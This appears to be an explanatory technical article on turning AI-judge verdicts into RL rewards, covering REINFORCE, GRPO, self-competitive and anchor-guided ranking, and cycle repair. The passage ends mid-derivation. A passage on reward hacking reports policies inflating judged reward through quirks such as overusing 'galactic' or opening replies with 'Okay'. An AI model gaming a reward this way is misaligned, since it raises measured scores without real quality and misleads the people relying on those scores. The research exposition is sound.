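# Rewards from ranking a policy's own samples against each other

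## How reinforcement learning from AI feedback turns sampled answers into updates

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a language model using another model, rather than a person, to judge its answers. Training repeats the same loop hundreds or thousands of times. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge's assessments become numbers, and an update rule uses those numbers to make the better answers slightly more likely and the worse ones slightly less likely. The judge can score each answer alone or pick the better of two. The update rule accepts only numbers, so pairwise choices must be converted, and researchers disagree about how. One proposal is to rank the model's own answers against each other and reward the winners.

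In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most work in this area treats the whole answer as a single action and each prompt as a separate problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) identifies this simplification as a contextual bandit. The goal is to adjust the policy's parameters θ so that the average reward r(x, y) of its answers goes up.

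### From a reward to a change in the policy

The rule that does this goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a family of algorithms under the name REINFORCE. If J(θ) is the average reward, its gradient (the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest) is

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

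where E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from the policy. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes answer y more probable. In words: for each sampled answer, take the direction that would make it more likely, multiply by its reward, and average.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of teaching material on policy optimization, derives the formula from the average reward. This is a sum over all answers of π(y | x) · r(x, y), and only the first factor depends on θ. By the chain rule, ∇π = π · ∇ log π, so the gradient is the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own answers, which can be estimated from a handful of samples. The derivation never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a judge's written opinion as well as from a formula, provided the opinion is converted into a number.

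The rule is very noisy when used without modification. Suppose a policy has only two possible answers to a prompt, A with reward 9 and B with reward 7, each with probability ½, and a single parameter that raises A's probability and lowers B's. The gradient of the log-probability is then +½ for A and −½ for B. Sampling A gives a step of 9 × ½ = +4.5, and sampling B gives 7 × (−½) = −3.5. The average step is +0.5, which correctly favors A. But half of the individual steps are expected to lower A's probability, and every step is at least seven times as large as the average.

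If we subtract 8 from both rewards, sampling A gives 1 × ½ = +0.5, and sampling B gives (−1) × (−½) = +0.5. The average step is unchanged, and the noise is gone. The 8 is a baseline, a quantity subtracted from the reward to reduce the noise of the update. The reward after this subtraction and any rescaling is called the advantage. Its sign determines whether the update makes the answer more or less likely.

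A baseline can never shift the average step so long as it does not depend on the answer, and the proof takes one line. The contribution of a baseline b to the expected update is

b · Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

with the sums running over all answers. Probabilities add up to one whatever θ is, so a push of equal weight on every answer cancels out. The condition matters: if b were the answer's own reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Williams accordingly required the baseline to be independent of the output, given the input and the parameters. His theorem left open which baseline is best.

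### The group-relative advantage

The natural choice is the reward that the policy earns on average for the prompt at hand, because an answer should count as good only if it beats what the policy usually does there. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict that average. The second network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics, dropped it. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of m answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

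Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₘ)) / std(r₁, …, rₘ)

Four answers with rewards 9, 7, 6 and 2 have a mean reward of 6. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 0 and 16, which average 6.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.55.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | +1.18 |
| B | 7 | +1 | +0.39 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | −4 | −1.57 |

Every token of answer A gets the weight +1.18, and every token of D gets −1.57. Answer C gets a weight of zero despite its reward of 6, so its tokens are pushed neither up nor down. The last column would be the same if the judge had awarded 19, 17, 16 and 12, or if every reward were doubled. GRPO therefore compares answers within the group even when the judge scores each one alone. The dispute is about whether the judge should compare the answers itself or leave the comparison to this arithmetic.

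The group mean slightly violates Williams's condition because it includes the answer's own reward. *Le Critique* (2026) shows that this is harmless, since it only multiplies every advantage by the constant (m − 1)/m compared with a leave-one-out baseline, which averages the rewards of the other answers. However, *ViRA* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation does bias the estimate.

GRPO also limits how far the policy can move. It clips the update when an answer's probability has changed too much since sampling, and it penalises divergence from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. In the original experiment, the policy was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled answers per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder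 MATH set.

How much the baseline matters in practice is less clear than the toy example suggests. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the group mean with a constant in tasks where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Only correct answers update the policy when the constant is 0, and only wrong ones when it is 1. Both versions reached about the same single-try accuracy as ordinary GRPO, as theory predicts when batches are large enough to average out the noise. However, an earlier study found that updating only on wrong answers worked better.

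### Why some tasks need a judge

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often supply the rewards by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running the code against tests. A short story or a counsellor's reply to a patient has no known solution. One substitute is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a model checks one by one. But Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and they argue that models trained on people's preferences can pick up qualities that are hard to list.

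The line between checkable and uncheckable tasks is also blurry. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices or piecewise functions, which can have many correct forms. Training raised the model's average score over a set of benchmarks from 13.31 to 16.30 with a rule-based checker, and to 31.80 with a large language model as the checker. With a third checker, a small model built to compare such answers, the score fell to 9.54, even though that checker had agreed with human labels on 82.74% of a set of deliberately difficult cases. The comparison covers a single base model, but it suggests that training on rewards from a judge that is right most of the time can still make a policy worse.

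For several years, people did most of the judging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. AI feedback replaces the annotators with a language model. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the company Anthropic, introduced the idea. A model wrote two answers to a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and a language model then answered a multiple-choice question about which answer better satisfied a written principle, such as avoiding harm. Those choices trained a preference model, which scored answers during reinforcement learning. People still provided the labels for helpfulness.

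Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, then compared AI feedback with human feedback directly. On a summarisation task, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which may have swayed the raters, but the gains remained after a correction for length. They also replaced the separate reward model with an off-the-shelf language model that graded each answer during training. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from the two-stage version with a grader of the same size 60% of the time.

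### The forms a verdict can take

A judge's output comes in roughly three forms. A pointwise score is a number the judge gives one answer without seeing the others. In the direct grading used by Lee and colleagues, for example, the prompt asked for a grade from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten grades, weighted by the probability the model gave to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A pairwise comparison is a verdict on which of two answers is better. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so careful researchers ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the results. In a listwise judgement, the judge reads several answers at once and scores each one.

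The judge may be a general-purpose model given instructions for judging, or a model trained for the job. Trained judges used to be language models modified to output a single number instead of text. A generative reward model instead writes out its verdict, often after several paragraphs of reasoning, and is usually trained to choose between two answers.

Scores and comparisons are linked by the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference:

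P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The trained model can score a single answer, even though all its training data are comparisons between two answers.

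Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can recover only differences between scores, since only differences enter the formula. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the absolute level of a score means nothing. GRPO removes this arbitrary constant by subtracting the group mean, and *DeepSeekMath* cites this fit with reward models trained on comparisons as an advantage of the algorithm. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that all answers fall in a single order, because it gives each answer one number. It therefore cannot represent a judge who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

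The judge's assessment, whatever its form, only approximates quality, and the update rule optimizes for that assessment. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it is supposed to measure. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write stories against a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward kept climbing for 200 steps, while the score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. In their counselling task, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The usual countermeasure is a penalty for straying from a reference model, which slows reward hacking but does not make the judge more accurate.

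### Three ways to fill in the reward

The update rule needs one number per answer, however that number is produced, but generative reward models are most naturally used to choose between two answers. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed two ways of turning such choices into rewards, as alternatives to scoring.

- Self-competitive ranking compares the policy's answers to a prompt with each other and rewards each one by how many of the others it beats.
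- Anchor-guided ranking compares each answer with a fixed set of reference answers, the anchors, and rewards it by how many of those it beats.
- Pointwise scoring with normalisation, the older practice, has the judge grade every answer alone and leaves the comparison to the group's mean and standard deviation.

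## Ranking a policy's samples against each other

The case for self-competitive ranking starts from a finding by Wang and colleagues that one reward model's greater accuracy in comparing answers mostly did not carry over to reinforcement learning. They trained two reward models on the same human preferences, both built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model: a discriminative model, which gave each answer a single number, and a generative model, which chose between two answers. The generative model was clearly more accurate on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which test whether a judge picks the right answer from a pair. But the policy trained with its rewards scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, while the policy trained with the discriminative model's rewards scored 30.5%.

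The comparison was slightly uneven because the generative model learned from the annotators' written reasons as well as their choices. That could explain its lead in ranking, but not why the lead shrank. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to how verdicts were converted into rewards. The model had learned to compare answers, but reinforcement learning used it to score them.

### Why a judge's confidence makes a poor score

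The usual way to convert a judge's comparisons into rewards is to use the judge's confidence. The policy first writes a reference answer by choosing the most likely token at every step. The judge then compares each sampled answer with this reference only, and the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the token naming the sampled answer as the winner.

Wang and colleagues object that confidence is not quality, since a judge can be certain that one answer is only slightly better. They also argue that written reasoning pushes the confidence to extremes. Once a judge has spent several paragraphs arguing for one answer, its verdict is nearly settled, so the verdict's probability is close to 0 or 1. To measure this, they trained a generative model to grade single answers, let it reason first, and recorded the probability of a favourable grade. The probability was below 0.1 in 42.3%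 of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%.

That model graded answers one at a time, so the figures do not describe the pairwise judge in the main experiments. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how widely pairwise judges spread their probability over the possible verdicts. Prompting a judge to write an explanation before choosing between two answers narrowed the spread, by an amount that depended heavily on the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.318 to 0.215 for Llama-3.1-8B, the model underlying the larger of the two judges in the ranking experiments.

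The group-relative advantage cannot correct this problem. Suppose the judge gives four answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. The first three advantages are +0.58 and the fourth is −1.73. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give exactly the same advantages. A fluctuation of one percentage point in the judge's confidence can therefore change the policy as much as a firm rejection.

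One option is to correct the probability instead of discarding it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) read a probability from a 26-billion-parameter model in a single pass, without written reasoning. They averaged it over both orders of the options and fitted two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers, so that roughly 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct. They also did not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences stayed small. Training on this reward raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 72.2% to 76.8% on 500 mathematics problems. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and a coin-toss reward added only 0.65 points.

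A probability can be a good reward, at least when it estimates whether something is true. A solution to a mathematics problem is correct or incorrect, so labelled examples can show whether about 80% of the solutions that the judge scores at 0.8 are correct, but nobody can check scores for poems this way. Wang and colleagues concede that the problem is the use of token probabilities as absolute rewards, not the probabilities themselves.

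### What the reward has to do

Their alternative begins with two requirements. Order preservation means that the answer the judge prefers must get the higher reward. Margin awareness means that the difference between two answers' rewards must be proportional to the difference in their quality.

The argument for margin awareness relies on the group-relative advantage, which stays the same when every reward in the group is multiplied by the same positive constant or has the same constant added. If the reward is r = b·q + d, where q is an answer's true quality and b > 0, the policy therefore gets the same update as it would if the reward were q itself. This does not show that win counts have that form. Wang and colleagues offer the intuition that a much better answer beats more of its rivals, but any strict ranking of four answers gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however far apart the answers are in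 quality.

### From verdicts to rewards

In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair of answers in a group. A group of m answers has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for the groups of 8 used in the main experiments. For each pair, the judge reads both answers in random order, reasons about them and names a winner. Each answer's reward is its number of wins times a constant α. With α = 0.1 and eight answers, rewards range from 0 to 0.7.

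This approach is appealing because the judge only has to compare samples, which is what it was trained to do. It doesn't have to choose between a 6 and a 7 for a story, or score consistently across prompts. And since the samples all come from the current policy, each is compared with others of roughly the same quality.

A judge that reasons before deciding can reach different verdicts on the same pair, so Wang and colleagues also tried running it eight times and taking the majority verdict. This reduces random variation but not a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers, because that bias affects all eight votes.

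In the experiments, performance was stable for values of the constant α between 0.05 and 0.5 and declined gradually above 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to amplified noise, but a likelier explanation is that a large α outweighs the format reward. When the policy wrote out its reasoning before answering, it earned an extra reward of 1 for using the required format. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel α if it scaled the whole reward, but it does not scale the format reward. At α = 0.1, breaking the format loses more reward than an answer can gain by beating all seven rivals. At α = 10, a single win earns ten times the format reward, so the policy has little incentive to keep to the format.

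An image-generation method from 2025 used win rates as rewards before the approach had its name. *AudioRSI* (2026), on models that reason about sound, divides the wins by the number of opponents, counts a tie as half a win, and adds the result to a reward for the correct final answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) computes a separate win rate for each criterion in a rubric and introduces the criteria one at a time, with half the weight on the newest. Some large developers also train on comparisons. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the Chinese company Moonshot used pairwise comparisons in the reward for its Kimi K2 model, and for Kimi K3 it used a judge that ranks answers in a tournament.

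### When the verdicts form a cycle

Counting wins can't preserve the judge's preferences when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because these preferences have no consistent order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward of any kind, not only one from the Bradley-Terry model, can represent the preferences over a set of answers if and only if they contain no such cycle.

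Cycles can arise even when judges are careful. For example, three readers might each rank the answers consistently, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single judge that weighs accuracy, style and completeness can produce the same kind of cycle.

Wang and colleagues repair cycles with a rule from voting theory that John Kemeny proposed in 1959. Out of all possible orders of the answers, the rule picks the one that contradicts the fewest votes, and therefore agrees with the most. If w(j, i) is the number of votes for answer j over answer i, the number of votes an order contradicts is the sum of w(j, i) over all pairs in which the order places i above j.

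In practice they use a shortcut. It fixes the order of the pair with the most lopsided vote, then the next most lopsided, and so on, skipping any verdict that would complete a cycle with those already fixed. Each answer's reward is α times the number of answers below it in the final order. Their proof covers Kemeny's exact rule, and the shortcut does not always find the same order. The shortcut is hardly needed for groups of eight, since a computer can check all 40,320 possible orders in about a second.

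An example with four answers and eight votes per pair shows how much depends on the repair.

| Pair | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 8–0 | A |
| B and D | 8–0 | B |
| B and C | 7–1 | B |
| A and B | 6–2 | A |
| C and D | 6–2 | C |
| C and A | 5–3 | C |

D loses to the other three samples, which form a cycle. Each of those three has two wins, so counting wins leaves them tied. The shortcut first fixes A and B above D, then B above C, then A above B. This puts A above C, so the shortcut discards the 5–3 verdict for C over A. The final order, A, B, C, D, contradicts 10 of the 48 votes. The next best order, B, C, A, D, contradicts 12, so the shortcut has found Kemeny's answer.

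One could also skip the majority decisions and add up the votes themselves. The same 48 votes then lead to three different updates:

| Answer | Wins | Advantage | Wins after repair | Advantage | Votes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 | 17 | +0.82 |
| B | 2 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 | 17 | +0.82 |
| C | 2 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 | 12 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 | 2 | −1.63 |

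The policy becomes more likely to write C with raw wins and less likely to write it after the repair. With added votes, C has no effect.

Dropping the 5–3 verdict seems right, since a judge who tossed a coin for each of the eight votes would produce a split at least that uneven 73% of the time. But one vote could have changed the result. If one more of the eight votes had gone to C, C would have beaten A 6–2, the same margin by which A beat B. The orders A, B, C, D and B, C, A, D would then contradict 11 votes each, and the sign of C's advantage would depend on how the program breaks ties. With a single vote per pair, the three verdicts in a cycle always have equal weight, so there is no weakest one to drop. The main experiments use the repair with the eight-vote version.

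### How much the repair helps

Cycles are fairly common. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several judges sets of four answers from a public benchmark and found cycles in 5% to 9% of the sets. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Cycles are probably more common in groups of eight samples from one policy, because such groups contain 56 possible trios instead of 4 and the samples tend to be close in quality. The rate also depends on the judge's prompt. One prompt produced cycles in only 2.3% of the sets, but the judge's accuracy with it was 76.8%, compared with 85.7% for a prompt that produced cycles in 6.7%. Cautious prompts lead to more ties, which cannot be part of a cycle.

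Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat most cycles as random error. In their simulation, 85.2% of the verdicts their repair removed were errors, compared with 20.1% of all verdicts. However, they built the simulation around a true ranking with independent mistakes, so none of its cycles could be genuine. They acknowledge that real preferences can be cyclic when answers excel in different ways, and that a repair may then remove valid verdicts.

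They also tested repair in training, with a 14-billion-parameter policy and five runs per method. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, training on raw win rates gave a score of 51.6 and training on repaired ones gave 52.9, with a standard deviation of about 1 between runs. Removing verdicts from cycles at random gave 51.6, the same as no repair. When they repeated the comparison with the same judge prompt, both scores were about a point lower, at 50.6 and 51.8, but repair again produced a small gain.

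In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the repair added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval2 with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it added 1.3 and 1.5 points, respectively. These numbers are hard to interpret without repeated runs. With the larger judge, ranking scored 38.7% on AlpacaEval2 with one vote per pair and 40.0% with eight votes and the repair. If the repair accounts for 1.9 points of the higher score, eight votes without it would have scored 38.1%, which is below the score with one vote. Either the extra votes lowered the score, which seems unlikely, or differences of this size are partly noise.

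### Results against score-based rewards

Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy in their main experiments. They took 6,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 7,500 for reinforcement learning from *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025). Bhaskar, Ye and Chen had used GRPO to train a model of the same size that rivalled Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two chat benchmarks. The judges were trained on about 40,500 human preferences with written reasons. Every reinforcement learning run used GRPO, and the runs differed in the source of the reward.

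The table gives the scores with the 8-billion-parameter judges, for a policy that reasons before it answers. AI judges graded the answers on the first three benchmarks, and the last two have known correct answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Discriminative score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
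| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, judge does not reason | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Self-competitive ranking, one vote | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Self-competitive ranking, eight votes and repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |

Ranking has the best score in every column, but some of these results are stronger evidence than others. ArenaHardV2 has 500 prompts, so the step from 7.8 to 9.0 amounts to about six more wins. On MMLU-Redux, one-vote ranking left the policy's score nearly unchanged, at 55.4 before reinforcement learning and 55.1 after it, while the score-based rewards lowered it by two to four points. The WildBench result is the most persuasive of the chat scores. Ranking beats the verdict probability there by 8.3 points, and the WildBench judge grades each answer alone, so the gain cannot come merely from using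 pairwise comparisons in both training and testing.

Stopping the judge from reasoning, the obvious way to avoid saturated probabilities, made little difference. AlpacaEval2 fell by 0.7 points and the other scores rose by 0.2 to 2.4. If saturation were the whole problem, this change should have closed much more of the gap. Part of ranking's advantage presumably comes from something simpler, such as comparing each sample with seven different responses instead of one.

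A further control supports that reading. Ranking makes more calls to the judge, which might help any method, so Wang and colleagues gave the probability-based method the same number of calls, using the 3-billion-parameter judge. Taking a majority vote over the extra calls raised its AlpacaEval2 score from 31.4% to 32.8%, while averaging the probabilities lowered it to 30.1%. Self-competitive ranking scored 36.4%. Asking the judge about different opponents evidently helped more than asking it repeatedly about the same reference answer. On MATH-500, though, ranking scored 45.6% and majority voting 45.2%, a difference of two problems out of 500.

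The pattern was less consistent for a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B. With the smaller judge, ranking raised its AlpacaEval2 score from 30.9% to 33.2% with one vote and to 35.6% with eight. Its MATH-500 score fell from 48.8% to 48.0% with one vote but rose to 50.0% with eight.

In one printed example of the difference, the prompt asks for a rock song with alternating rhymes. The policy trained on verdict probabilities writes a chorus whose lines all rhyme, ending in "bear", "care", "there" and "share". The policy trained with self-competitive ranking alternates the rhymes in its opening lines, which end in "two", "mend", "through" and "end". This is only one example, and Wang and colleagues selected it.

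The experiments only cover policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and the results have no error bars. The researchers chose which checkpoint of each run to report by using an AI judge and the AlpacaEval2 procedure on separate prompts, which may inflate every method's AlpacaEval2 scores. No people rated the answers. GPT-5 was the final judge on AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2, and although it is much stronger than the judges used in training, it may favor some of the same kinds of answers.

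*RankBuffer* (2026) proposes a ranking method that takes less compute and tests it against self-competitive ranking, among other methods. The policy was Qwen3-8B, the judge was an off-the-shelf model with about 30 billion parameters, and each prompt had its own rubric. Self-competitive ranking had the highest average over four benchmarks, 57.7, compared with 57.3 for the new method and 53.1 for GRPO with pointwise scores. A method nearly identical to self-competitive ranking, which also compared all pairs but turned the win rates into evenly spaced ranks, averaged 56.4, so a gap of about a point may mean little.

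The larger concern is that the same model judged the training and the tests. Self-competitive ranking took the policy from 31.1% to 82.9% on AlpacaEval2, and some of that rise may reflect the judge's particular preferences. Liu, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training with a Qwen judge and testing with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The differences they found were smaller and less uniform. Plain win rates beat pointwise scores by 51.6 to 48.4 on Arena-Hard and by 8.44 to 8.12 on a ten-point writing benchmark. Pointwise scores did better on MT-Bench, which tests short conversations, by 7.93 to 7.58 on the first turn and 7.39 to 7.10 on the second.

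## Ranking samples against fixed reference answers

In self-competitive ranking, an answer's reward depends on the policy's other answers in the same group, so a mediocre poem gets a high reward in a weak group and a low one in a strong group. Anchor-guided ranking, the second method that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps the pairwise comparisons but compares the policy's answers with the same fixed reference answers throughout training.

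### How anchor-guided ranking works

Before training, a frozen reference policy writes n answers to each prompt. These are the anchors. During training, the policy samples a group of m answers, and the judge compares each sample with each anchor. The reward is

r(x, yᵢ) = α · (number of anchors that yᵢ beats)

The main experiments use 8 samples, 8 anchors and α = 0.1, so rewards range from 0 to 0.8. Each group takes 64 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair of samples, but each sample is compared about as often, 8 times instead of 7. The method doesn't need to resolve cycles, because the judge never compares two samples with each other and so cannot contradict their final order.

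Comparing answers against anchors can also measure how far apart they are in quality. Under self-competitive ranking, four strictly ordered answers always get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Against eight anchors, the same answers might win 8, 7, 2 and 1 times, for advantages of +1.15, +0.82, −0.82 and −1.15. The two good answers get similar updates, and so do the two bad ones. This works only if the anchors vary in quality. If all eight were equally good, a sample would tend to beat either all of them or none.

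### The argument for a fixed opponent

Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed opponent gives training a fixed objective. Suppose the anchors came from the current policy instead. The average reward J(θ) would then depend on the policy's parameters in two ways, through the answers being judged and through their opponents, and the gradient would have two terms:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ] + E[ ∇r(x, y) ]

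The first term is the usual REINFORCE gradient. The second, which they call baseline drift, is the change in rewards as the opponents improve. The same answer might beat six of eight opponents early in training but only two later. If the anchors come from a frozen policy, the second term is zero, and an answer gets the same reward throughout training, apart from randomness in the judge.

Ranking samples against fixed reference answers keeps the reward for a given answer fixed, but the argument for doing so doesn't show that changing rewards are harmful. GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward, so an unchanged answer's advantage still falls as the other samples improve.

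### Results against self-competitive ranking

Wang and colleagues' experiments allow 12 matched comparisons between the two methods. They pair a Llama policy with two sizes of judge and a Qwen policy with one size. They test each pairing with and without written reasoning by the policy, and with one vote or eight.

| Benchmark | Anchors ahead | Tied | Anchors behind | Average lead of anchors (points) |
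|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.0 |
| ArenaHardV2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| WildBench | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | 9 | 0 | 3 | 1.3 |
| MATH-500 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

Anchor-guided ranking with the larger judge and eight votes achieved the highest AlpacaEval2 score in the experiments, 41.3%, compared with 40.0% for self-competitive ranking. Over all 12 comparisons, however, the two methods are level on that benchmark. Anchor-guided ranking has a small but consistent lead on ArenaHardV2 and MATH-500. On MMLU-Redux, its lead averages 3.4 points for the Qwen policy and 0.3 for Llama.

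Wang and colleagues also varied the number of anchors, using the smaller judge and groups of 8 and 16 samples. Scores rose as they added anchors, but by less each time. Eight or 16 anchors were enough for a substantial gain, and at 256 the scores levelled off or fell slightly. They attribute this to a lack of diversity among so many answers from one policy, which makes many comparisons redundant.

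Redundant comparisons do no harm, so redundancy would explain a plateau better than a decline. The scaling constant α may explain the decline better. If α stayed at 0.1, using 256 anchors would raise the maximum reward from 0.8 to 25.6. The ranking reward would then outweigh the format reward, as it does in self-competitive ranking when α is too large.

### Other choices of reference

The reference can also be a single answer by a stronger model. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method as a baseline. A sample earned 1 if it beat an answer written by GPT-4o and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward raised a Llama policy's average over six scores from 24.3 to 39.9, compared with 35.8 for plain pointwise grades from 1 to 10 and 40.1 for grades guided by a rubric for each prompt. A Qwen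 policy reached 67.0 with comparisons, 63.0 with plain grades and 67.1 with rubric-guided grades. On creative writing, however, plain grades did slightly better than comparisons for both policies.

A single reference can only divide the group into winners and losers, and if it is too strong, every sample loses. If a policy wins 5% of its comparisons and the results are independent, all eight samples in a group will lose about 66% of the time. All the rewards are then zero, so the update is also zero. Huang and colleagues point out that such groups can halt learning.

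A reference drawn from the group itself is never far above or below the policy's level. In the pivot method of Aggarwal and colleagues, the program picks one sample at random, and the judge compares it with each of the others in both orders, giving both answers a score from 0 to 10. Each answer's reward is its average score. They tested the method on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers:

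| Judging method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard 2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

Comparing every sample with a single pivot worked slightly better than pointwise scoring on these measures and worse than comparing all pairs. On hard prompts, it did not change the policy's performance. With only one pivot, the results depend heavily on which sample the program happens to pick.

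*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used a random member of the group as a temporary reference, but with a simpler reward. A sample gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it does not, and the method uses this reward directly as the advantage. An unusually good reference would therefore make almost every sample in its group less likely, including good ones. To prevent this, the method discards a prompt if at least 13 of its 16 rewards have the same sign. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, this would remove about four in ten prompts, because a randomly chosen reference is often among the best or worst few samples.

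Jia and colleagues compared their method with GRPO using scores from a conventional reward model. When training started from a 32-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, their method scored 3.84 on an in-house writing test, while the score-trained policy scored 2.83 and had started to produce gibberish. When training started from a fine-tuned model, the gap was smaller, 3.93 to 3.69. Human raters preferred the comparison-trained policy in 28 of 166 cases and the score-trained one in 18, and called the rest ties, so its lead with raters could be due to chance. The two methods also used different judges, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the reference.

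### Anchors and quantiles

The share of anchors that a sample beats estimates the share it would beat of all the answers the reference policy might write. For a sample that would beat half of those answers, the estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points with 8 anchors and 3 points with 256. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of anchors, so the first few anchors reduce it the most.

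Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use a similar share as the reward, but calculate it from scores. A reward model scores several answers from the reference policy, and each training answer earns the fraction of them that score no higher than it does:

q(x, y) = P( r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) ), where y′ is an answer from the reference policy

This is the answer's quantile in the reference policy's distribution of scores. If a judge always preferred the answer with the higher score, anchor-guided ranking would estimate this quantile multiplied by α times the number of anchors.

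Their reason for using quantiles is mathematical. Suppose the goal is a high average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. The best possible policy then gives answer y the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

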